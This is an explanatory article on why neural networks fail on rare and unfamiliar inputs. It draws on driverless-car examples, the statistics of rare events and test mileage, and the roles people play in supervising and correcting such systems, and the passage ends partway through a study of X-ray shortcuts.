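# Why Deep Learning Fails on Rare and Unfamiliar Events, and the Case for Keeping Humans in the Loop

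## Learned models, unfamiliar conditions and the role of a human backup

Deep learning is a method of building software by fitting a neural network to examples instead of writing out rules. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. These networks translate text, read medical scans, forecast the weather and steer cars. They tend to perform well in conditions that resemble their examples and less predictably in others. Some of the situations that matter most are so rare that the examples include few or none of them. A common precaution is to have a person ready to step in.

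A driverless car might come to a junction where the light is red but a police officer is waving traffic through. Most human drivers would go, as California law allows. The rule, which the legal reference site FindLaw lists as current in January 2026, requires drivers to obey a signal "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer". Whether the car goes depends on how engineers trained its neural network and whether the training examples included anything like the officer.

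### Fitting a network to examples

Each training example pairs an input with the right answer, or label. For a network that reads junctions, the input might be a camera image and the label "stop" or "go". The network computes an answer, and a loss function turns the gap between that answer and the label into a number, which is larger the worse the answer. Training software then nudges the parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this over small batches of examples many times. The quantity it drives down is an average:

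average loss = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, f is the network, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of example i, and ℓ is the loss. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls this average the empirical risk, as statisticians do. The risk itself is the expected loss over the whole population of situations that the examples came from. Engineers want a low risk but can compute only the empirical risk, and because that is an average, a handful of unusual examples barely changes it.

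The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. For the car, it might be dry daytime junctions in one city, nearly all of them without an officer. The data set is a finite sample from that distribution, so it can easily lack situations that the distribution contains.

### What a test score is evidence for

A network can reach a perfect score on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers hold some examples back and measure the error on those. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* shows that the uncertainty in this measurement shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. About 10,000 examples give 95% confidence that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true one, or about 15,000 if the guarantee must hold exactly for a finite sample. Theorists can also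 derive guarantees before any testing, but for deep networks these would require an impractical number of training examples, perhaps trillions, so practitioners rely on testing instead.

This arithmetic assumes that the training and test data come independently from identical distributions, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* states for the standard setting. A score of 99% on 10,000 daytime images from Phoenix is strong evidence of how the network will perform in Phoenix by day, but no evidence of how it will perform in Boston in snow. It may do well there, but someone would have to test it. Even in Phoenix, the score is an average. If officers direct traffic at fewer than one junction in a hundred, a network can get every one of those junctions wrong and still reach 99%.

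*When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on how driverless cars should deal with people who direct them, cites a network that correctly identified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. The network was tested under controlled conditions on a standard set of gestures, so these results can't be assumed to apply to an officer who improvises while half hidden behind a van.

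### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. Researchers sort shifts by splitting the joint probability of inputs x and labels y into factors. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, gives the standard version:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

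P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely a label is given the input. Any of these can change.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The textbook recounts a real case that was more expensive. A start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men, and because healthy older men were hard to recruit, it took its healthy samples from university students. A model could easily have told the two groups apart by age, hormone levels, diet and other differences unrelated to the disease, but those differences would not have reliably separated sick from healthy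 among real patients.

Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while each outcome looks as it always did. During an epidemic a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Something similar happens to the car during a power cut, when officers take over many junctions at once and "go" becomes the right answer more often than the training data would suggest. (Hodge and colleagues use the term more loosely, to cover the arrival of a class that the training labels lacked.)

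A change in the relation between input and answer itself is usually called concept shift or concept drift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks, where the same drink has different names in different parts of the United States. The car would meet concept shift in a country where police used a familiar arm movement for a different command. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates concept shift as perhaps the hardest of these changes to adapt to, because the relation between input and answer is what a model is trained to estimate.

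The example of the officer at the red light shows that how we classify a shift depends on what the network receives. If its only input is the colour of the light, red used to mean stop and now means go, which is concept shift. If it receives the whole scene, only the input is unfamiliar, because an officer's signal always overrode the light. Real conditions also combine different kinds of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses cases in which inputs and label frequencies shift together, and notes the criticism that assuming only one kind of shift is inadequate for common tasks.

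Engineers can correct for some shifts. If only the inputs have changed, they can weight each training example by the ratio of its probability in the new conditions to its probability in the old ones, and then retrain the model. If officers appear at ten times as many junctions, the examples with officers count roughly ten times as much. This method fails for inputs that the old conditions could never produce, because there are no training examples of them to weight. Without any assumption about how the new conditions relate to the old ones, no method works. In the textbook's example, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, so no one could detect the change from the pictures alone.

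### Rare events and unfamiliar inputs

A tail event is one so rare that it seldom or never appears in the training data, though it may be quite possible. Different tail events call for different treatment. Suppose a company has recorded a million junction crossings, and forty of them show an officer overruling a red light. The network has examples to learn from, and engineers can give those forty more weight. If none of the million shows it, although officers do work on those streets, the sample has missed the event by chance, and more recording of the same kind would eventually capture it.

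If the company recorded only on motorways, however, or in a simulator whose programmers never modelled a police officer, more recording of the same kind would not help, and the engineers would have to change the source of the data. The data set would contain no officers whether chance or the collection method kept them out, so anyone trying to tell which it was needs to know how the company gathered the data.

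An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would never, or almost never, produce it. The officer is clearly OOD for the network trained on motorway data. For the network whose million training crossings happened not to include him, whether he is OOD depends on how improbable he was, and there is no sharp cutoff. It also depends on the model, so snow is OOD for a car trained on data from Phoenix but routine for one trained on data from Oslo.

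Being out of distribution (OOD) is different from being outside the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers have designed a driving system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, includes geography, time of day, weather and road features among these conditions. Designers choose the domain, but the training distribution depends on the data actually collected, so the two may not match. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. Training choices can also cause the network to miss a particular sign even when there is no shortage of data.

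Police officers are probably a similar case to the rare European sign. A company that offers rides in a city centre can hardly exclude them from its domain, but data on them is scarce, at least in public. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of data sets for road scenes, found only one public data set of police gestures. It consists of 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people imitating eight standard Chinese gestures. The task is difficult even with good data. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) points out that the car has to interpret continuous video using only past frames, and that its interpretation must stay stable while the officer's arms move from one pose to the next.

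However, public data is a poor guide to what the companies have. Leftlane News' *Waymo van successfully navigates intersection with broken traffic light* (2019) describes a video that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, released in February 2019. In it, a van stops at a dead traffic light and waits for an officer's signal. *When Stopping Fails* cites an independent review according to which some commercial robotaxis now respond to police gestures, but the paper also cites incidents in which driverless cars ignored them.

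### Where a person can stand in the loop

A system has a human in the loop if a person makes, approves or can correct its decisions while it operates. The officer does not count. SAE International considers the case of an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, and concludes that such an officer is not driving the car remotely, merely creating conditions for the system to sense. The person in the loop is someone with a role in the system itself, and in a car that role depends on the level of automation. SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and the important ones here are these:

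- Level 2: the system steers and controls speed, while a driver watches the road and corrects it whenever necessary.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving within its design domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving within its design domain and copes with its own failures, without relying on anyone to take over.

A Level 2 driver supervises the car constantly. At the junction, the driver sees the officer, notices that the car isn't moving, and drives on, so the car doesn't need to detect that anything is unusual. A Level 3 car does, because the person may be doing something else until the system issues a request to intervene. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International gives an example similar to the one at the junction, in which a Level 3 car in congested motorway traffic detects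 emergency responders directing everyone to the exit and hands over to the person in the driver's seat.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 car with no driver must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. It may stop in its lane or leave the flow of traffic first. At the red light the car has already stopped, so it can stay there while the officer waves and a queue forms behind it. *When Stopping Fails* questions whether stopping should be the default.

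The alternative is to consult an adviser on call. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a driverless car that has met a situation it cannot manage, and the car still does the driving. The assistant might look through the cameras, recognise an obstacle as an empty bag and tell the car to proceed, or explain what an officer wants. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by where the car uses the person's input. The person is assisting if the input enters the stages at which the car senses its surroundings or plans its path, and driving if it goes straight to the controls. The distinction does not depend on the operator's equipment, so someone who turns a steering wheel only to show the car which way to go round an obstacle is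 still assisting.

An adviser who is not watching can help only if the car sends a request, which it will not do if it misreads the officer with full confidence.

In some systems, the person only approves individual decisions. German law has provided for this since 2021 through a "technical supervisor" for Level 4 vehicles. As Shi and colleagues describe the rules, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic regulation must enter a minimal risk condition and notify the supervisor. A car that detects the red light but cannot interpret the officer's signals would classify its situation this way. The supervisor can then approve a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed or suggest another, but the vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and may reject it if it would put someone at risk. Shi and colleagues class this as remote assistance, so approval is best thought of as a narrow form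 of advice. Waymo has a similar arrangement in the United States. In a blog post quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the company wrote that its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but may occasionally request "a confirmation check".

The remaining role is the teacher, who labels or corrects data. Hodge and colleagues note that detecting an OOD input may lead to updates to the data and the model as well as immediate human intervention. In the junction example, someone reviews the recording, labels the officer's gesture "proceed", and adds it to the training data, so the next network will have at least one example of an officer to learn from. Strictly speaking, this person is outside the loop, because the correction comes too late for the car that was waiting at the light.

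## How rare events escape the training data

A person who labels recordings can teach the network only about events that the cars have recorded. Whether a given event is among the recordings depends on how often it happens and how far the cars have driven. If an event has probability p per mile, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance that it never happens in N miles is

(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−pN)

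An event that happens on average once per 10 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from 10 million miles of driving, a 5% chance of being absent from 30 million, and almost no chance of being absent from 100 million.

In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compares such events to lottery jackpots. A Powerball ticket has a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the jackpot, so by the formula above, a sample of a million tickets has about a 0.3% chance of including a jackpot. Yet the jackpot is why many people buy a ticket. Severe crashes also matter far more than their frequency suggests.

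### Missing mass

A fleet of cars has to deal with many kinds of rare event. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared in the data. If it is 2%, about one in fifty of the next events will be of a kind missing from the data. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating the missing mass to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

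It may seem impossible to estimate the probability of things that nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate does it by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

This works because removing an observation from the data leaves its kind missing exactly when that kind appeared only once. The share of observations whose kind appeared only once is therefore the share that would have been new if they had come last.

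Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of surprise on the road, and each occurs once per 10 million miles. A car then meets a surprise of some kind every 100 miles on average. The formula gives the following:

| Miles driven | Kinds not yet seen | Average distance to the next new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 110 miles |
| 10 million | 37% | 270 miles |
| 30 million | 5% | 2,000 miles |
| 100 million | 0.005% | 2.2 million miles |

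After 10 million miles, the fleet has met about 100,000 surprises, and about 37,000 kinds have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is therefore 37%, which is correct. After 100 million miles, the fleet has met about a million surprises, but only about 45 kinds have appeared exactly once, and new kinds have almost stopped appearing.

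*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that the estimate is not reliable for every distribution, and that no estimator can be reliable without some assumption about how the probabilities are spread. The estimate also depends on what someone decides to count as a kind. If an officer in a raincoat is a different kind from an officer in short sleeves, the data will contain more kinds that appear only once, and the estimated missing mass will be higher.

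### Why a heavy tail is worse

In the example above, every kind of surprise is equally common, so a fleet that drives far enough finds nearly all of them. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a great many kinds of rare event together make up a substantial share of all events, and most of these kinds are much rarer than the surprises in the example.

In a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds, each with one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, the engineers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, so the engineers see only 1% of them in the same billion miles. Even if they fix every one they see, the average distance between surprises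 rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Before the fixes, the failure rate is the same in both worlds, so the engineers could not use it alone to tell which world they were in. They could tell from the Good–Turing estimate, because nearly every surprise logged in the second world would have occurred only once.

In practice some kinds are more common than others. A standard model is a power law, in which the k-th commonest kind has probability proportional to k^(−a), with a greater than 1. A smaller a means a heavier tail. After N miles, the data contains most of the kinds with a probability above about 1/N and lacks most of those below it. The dividing line falls at about the N^(1/a)-th kind, and the total probability of the kinds beyond rank k shrinks as k^(1−a). Together these give

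missing mass ∝ N^(1/a − 1)

For a = 2, the missing mass is inversely proportional to the square root of the mileage, so ten times as much driving cuts it by a factor of about 3. For a = 1.25, cutting it by a factor of 10 would take 100,000 times as much driving. In the example with equally common kinds, going from 10 million to 100 million miles cut the missing mass by a factor of about 8,000. A heavy tail also makes the missing mass harder to estimate. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that for power laws the Good–Turing estimate converges slowly, and that no other estimator can do much better. For a = 2, a hundred times as many observations cut the Good–Turing estimate's relative error by a factor of only about 3.

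Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a heavy tail could defeat any development process of driving, finding failures and fixing them. Koopman also doubts that retraining always fixes a failure that engineers have found, and expects the tail to remain a problem for the foreseeable future. The 2026 essay adds that an event can be new even if everything in it is familiar. If a person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, they may be about to cross, and the car should wait and then go. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent data set contains people, poles and stop signs, but there are far more combinations of objects than objects.

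It is still uncertain how heavy the tail of driving is. A 2018 slide by Koopman has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and neither the slides nor the essay gives a measured value of a. The argument also counts every unseen kind of situation as a failure, but a car that copes with some of them will do better than the missing mass suggests. How often networks manage this is a separate question.

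### Rare events that are in the data

Even when the data contains a rare event, the network may learn little from it, partly because a few unusual examples barely change the average loss. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road facing oncoming traffic. A car that fails in this situation every time has a dangerous fault, but training puts almost no pressure on the network to correct it.

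Engineers could minimise the largest loss instead of the average loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) observe in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that deep learning mostly uses the average, partly because software can conveniently minimise it a few examples at a time. A single mislabelled picture can also dominate the largest loss.

The other difficulty is noise. Each small batch of examples gives only an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, consider a case in which only safety-critical examples, a fraction p of the total, carry useful information, while the contributions of ordinary examples average out to zero. Including the ordinary examples leaves the expected gradient unchanged but multiplies the variance of the estimate by at least 1/p. If one example in a million is critical, the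 ordinary examples make the variance at least a million times higher.

Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity because they measure rarity in powers of ten. If an event is ten times less frequent, the lower bound on the variance is ten times higher. The theorem assumes that ordinary and critical examples produce gradients of similar size, which they say is roughly true early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. Later, a network that has mastered ordinary driving might get only small gradients from ordinary examples, and much of the noise would then disappear.

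Some of their other points don't depend on the theorem. Techniques for unbalanced data, such as giving rare classes more weight, usually work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to 1. Safer cars make the problem harder because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, explains that training needs near misses as well as crashes, so that the network has examples of how to avoid a crash.

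Liu and Feng say that the main problem is rarity combined with the huge number of variables in a driving scene, and that whether the tail is long is not essential. They disagree with Koopman less than it seems, because they are describing how hard it is to learn any one rare event. The shape of the tail affects how much risk remains after engineers have dealt with the events they know about.

### Mobileye's argument for slow scaling

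The noise from ordinary driving may persist because ordinary driving often has several right answers, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. A driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the recording shows only one choice. So even after a network has learned that both are fine, each new example pushes it towards one or the other.

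Their model has one common type of input, which makes up 90% of the examples and has two correct labels, chosen by a coin flip. Many rare types share the other 10% according to a power law, and each has a single fixed label. Over T training steps, the signal from a rare type of probability p grows in proportion to pT. The random pushes from the common type mostly cancel out, but what remains grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. For the signal to exceed the noise, T must be at least about

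1 / (d · p²)

In this model, an event ten times rarer takes ten times as much data to see but a hundred times as much training to learn. The error therefore falls as T^(−(a−1)/2a), with half the exponent for missing mass. Ten times the data cuts the error by a factor of 1.8 when a = 2, and by a factor of less than 1.3 when a = 1.25. For a = 1.25, *Driving The Long Tail* calculates that getting from one error in a hundred to one in a million would take 10^40 times as much data.

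Mobileye develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and it has a commercial interest in the claim that collecting more data is not enough. It published the argument alongside the Mobileye announcement of Meteor and Genario, its tools for dealing with rare scenarios. The mathematics doesn't depend on who wrote it, but some of the assumptions are strong:

- The rare types have nothing to do with each other, so learning one never helps with another. On real roads, a fallen motorcyclist looks a good deal like a fallen cyclist.
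- The extra noise matters only for events with a probability below about 1/d. If d is a million, an event that makes up one example in 100,000 becomes learnable about as soon as it appears.
- The analysis treats each training step as a new example, but engineers can go through the same data many times.
- The network has a single hidden layer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do worse, but they do not prove it.

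The argument also fits the evidence poorly. It is meant to explain why the error of language models falls so slowly, with an exponent that Mobileye puts below 0.1. But a = 2, the value it gives as typical of language, produces an exponent of 0.25. An exponent of 0.1 requires a = 1.25, and the argument includes no measurements from language or driving to support that value. The model provides a plausible reason for slow progress on rare events, but its figure of 10^40 is not a forecast for any real car.

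### What a single example is worth

Real networks often fit even their rarest training examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that deep networks typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, including oddities and mislabelled pictures, even when they get only 50–80% right on new data. Feldman proved that memorizing such examples, which statisticians traditionally regarded as a fault, can be necessary for near-optimal accuracy on new data when the data has a heavy tail, meaning that rare cases together make up a substantial share of it.

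By Feldman's definition, a network has memorised a label if it gets that example right after training on it but probably would not have done so otherwise. Suppose a kind of event appears once in n examples. Its true frequency may be around 1/n, in which case more of the same will come along and memorising the example will pay off. Or it may be a freak that will almost never recur, in which case memorising it gains almost nothing. One example can't show which it is. In a heavy tail, the kinds with frequencies around 1/n add up to a substantial share of the total, so the best policy is to memorise all the one-offs, freaks included. In the simplest case the theorem is

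error ≥ best possible error + τ · (expected number of one-offs the network gets wrong)

where τ is the average true frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once.

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, with the k-th most common kind having a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the training examples are one-offs, meaning the only example of their kind. By the Good–Turing estimate, a new example therefore has about a 17% chance of belonging to a kind absent from the training data. If there are ten equally common labels, guessing gets nine-tenths of those cases wrong, so the lowest possible error rate is about 15%. An algorithm that fails to fit the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

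So engineers who discard odd single recordings as noise are likely to lose accuracy, and techniques that limit memorisation, such as compressing a network to fit a smaller computer, can harm performance most on rare groups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of them. If that holds for driving, it would ease Koopman's worry about combinations. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical data sets, and that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong.

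### How Waymo selected rare scenes

If rare examples are this valuable, it makes sense to search the logs for them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this to build a public data set of 4,021 short driving segments for end-to-end driving, in which a network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions.

The researchers combined hand-written rules with AI models that interpret images and text, and sorted scenes into 11 categories. The criteria cover animals on the road, flooding, cyclists losing control, emergency vehicles blocking the way and, only within the construction zone category, uniformed people directing traffic. To check how selective the method was, they ran it on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. The automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of what the search found, leaving about 0.03% of the total.

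That is roughly one mile in 3,000, which is rare for a human driver but not for a large fleet. This figure combines all the categories, so a particular event within one of them may be far rarer. A search of this kind also works best for events that someone has thought to describe. An event that fits none of the criteria, and that the labeling software has misread, may well go unnoticed in the logs.

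Training on the selected scenes helped a little. Xu and colleagues scored driving plans out of 10 by comparing them with plans that human experts had rated. Adding the data set's 2,037 training segments raised a simple model's score on similar rare scenes from 7.14 to 7.22. With so few segments, this result is weak evidence of what a much larger collection could achieve.

### Why test driving meets the same limit

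Rare failures are hard to measure as well as hard to learn from. Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a failure. If the true failure rate were 3/N per mile, the chance of seeing no failures would be exp(−3), or about 5%. The fleet's engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N, a result known as the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies this kind of calculation to deaths on American roads. The benchmark was the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they do at least as well, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within about 20% would take around 8.8 billion miles, because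 it requires close to a hundred deaths. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

RAND estimated that a fleet of 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one participant asked why the fleet should be so small, and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. Another participant objected that the calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers have other reasons for confidence before a car goes on the road, and the mileage adds to them. But the objector accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence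 after a safe record depends heavily on the confidence people had before it.

The mileage has grown greatly since then. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the company counted more than 270 million by the end of June, so it was adding about 50 million a quarter. It had almost reached RAND's lower figure, but at that pace it would take more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

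For outcomes less extreme than death, Waymo's record is already strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo gives a human benchmark of 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.01 for its own cars. Over 270 million miles, the benchmark implies about 57 such crashes and Waymo's rate about three, a gap too large to be chance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million of the driverless miles and reports, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. The record is not yet strong evidence about deaths, because at the national rate in the RAND report even human drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles.

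Analysts have pointed out that all these miles were on urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A good average on those roads doesn't show how many kinds of dangerous event are still missing from the data.

Developers can reduce the test mileage they need by building a catalogue of hazardous scenarios and checking that a self-driving car handles each one. The international standard ISO 21448 sets out such a process. But *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that with a heavy tail of rare hazards, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost more than any company can afford, even if the car handles every scenario in the catalogue.

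## What a neural network does away from its training data

However far a fleet drives, its cars will eventually encounter something missing from the training data. The network will still produce an answer, because it computes an output for every input. How wrong the answer is depends partly on how the input differs from the training examples and partly on which cues the network learned to use. If the network is steering, its earlier mistakes also matter.

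### Straight lines beyond the data

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network amounts to one weighted sum plus a constant, so its output changes linearly with its input. If someone keeps scaling up an input, the units eventually stop switching. From then on, the output follows a straight line, regardless of the true relationship between input and output.

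Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a network's predictions usually become nearly linear a short distance from the training data. For two-layer networks, in the idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps, they proved that the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, with a discrepancy that shrinks as 1/t at distance t. They then trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Just outside the training range, a straight line already fitted the predictions almost perfectly (R² was always above 0.99), so the networks failed to extrapolate squares, square roots and cosines.

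For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. Suppose a network has learned this relationship from speeds up to 20 m/s. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 40 metres and is rising at a rate of 4 metres for each extra m/s. If the network continues at that slope, it predicts 120 metres at 40 m/s, but the true distance is 160 metres.

Engineers could fix this by giving the network v² instead of v, because braking distance is a straight line when plotted against v². Xu and colleagues argue that some specialised networks extrapolate well because someone has built the right curve into their inputs or architecture. Engineers must know the right curve to do this, which is harder for a street scene, or for an AI weather model that must forecast heat beyond anything in its records, than for braking distance.

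Even when the true relationship is a straight line, a network may get it wrong if its training data lacks variety. "How Neural Networks Extrapolate" proves that a ReLU network learns a linear relationship correctly everywhere if it has enough examples and they cover every direction around the origin. In the paper's experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when one input stayed constant throughout training. A network trained only on dry roads has the same limitation, because road friction never varied in its examples.

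### Drifting back to a blind guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less familiar, the outputs of their networks often drifted towards a constant. That constant was usually close to the best guess anyone could make without seeing the input, which is the fixed answer with the lowest average loss on the training data. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each label. If 70% of a network's junction examples are labelled "go", its output would drift towards 70% "go" as pictures became less familiar, whatever they showed. For a network trained to predict a number by minimising squared error, the guess is the average of the numbers in its training data.

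The experiments covered eight image and text data sets. The researchers measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a separate, simple model to distinguish those inputs from the training data. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant.

The researchers propose that training tunes each layer to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches few of these patterns, so the signal weakens as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are fixed numbers that the network adds regardless of the input. The researchers measured the weakening directly, and also found that the biases alone produced something close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

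The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. A speed or a temperature can go beyond its training range, and the network's output then follows the straight line. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so a photograph becomes unfamiliar through its content instead, which makes drift more likely. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues also assumes inputs of limited size.

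There are exceptions even among images. Pictures that the researchers altered to fool a classifier pushed its outputs away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same to a network that estimates age. The network gave higher age estimates for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The researchers say they can't yet fully predict when drift will occur.

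Whether this drift is safe depends on the constant that the outputs drift towards. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess among ten classes earns −3.5 on average, so as the outputs drifted towards the averages, abstaining had the highest predicted reward and the network abstained increasingly often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right label in its training. Engineers can therefore make a network fall back on a cautious answer, but they have to design the loss function to do so. The only pretrained language model in these tests was DistilBERT, which is tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to today's largest models.

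### Rising confidence without evidence

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, "go" and "stop", the usual formula is

confidence in "go" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score for "go" − score for "stop")))

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for a ReLU classifier, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor α drives the confidence in one class towards 100%. This happens because, once α is large enough, each class's score is a straight line in α, and the gap between any two lines with different slopes grows without limit.

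Suppose that beyond the last switch the score for "go" is 2α and the score for "stop" is α + 1. The gap is then α − 1:

| Scaling factor α | Gap between scores | Confidence in "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 6 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 11 | 10 | 99.995% |

The network goes from complete uncertainty to near certainty without any new evidence about the junction. Engineers often make an overconfident classifier less confident by dividing all its scores by a constant, but here the network would still become nearly certain at a larger α.

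Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Most of the scaled-up noise exceeded the maximum brightness of a valid image, and the theorem does not strictly apply to inputs whose values are limited to a fixed range. But when the researchers cut the values back to the valid range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on almost all of the images.

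Even without any scaling, the CIFAR-10 network was 80% confident on average on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, compared with 95% on its own test photographs. This drop fits the drift that Kang and colleagues describe, but the network had not drifted far, since the best guess without seeing the image would give each of the ten classes 10%.

The researchers also retrained the network to be unsure about noise. Its average confidence fell to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on photographs of other kinds of objects, which look more like its training data.

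Most large pretrained models are transformers, which rescale the signals between layers and combine them in ways that are not piecewise linear. The theorems on straight lines and on confidence therefore don't apply to these models. They can still be confidently wrong for other reasons, such as having learned the wrong cue.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other conditions. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documented a case with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health and from Indiana University's network.

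The researchers trained a network on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

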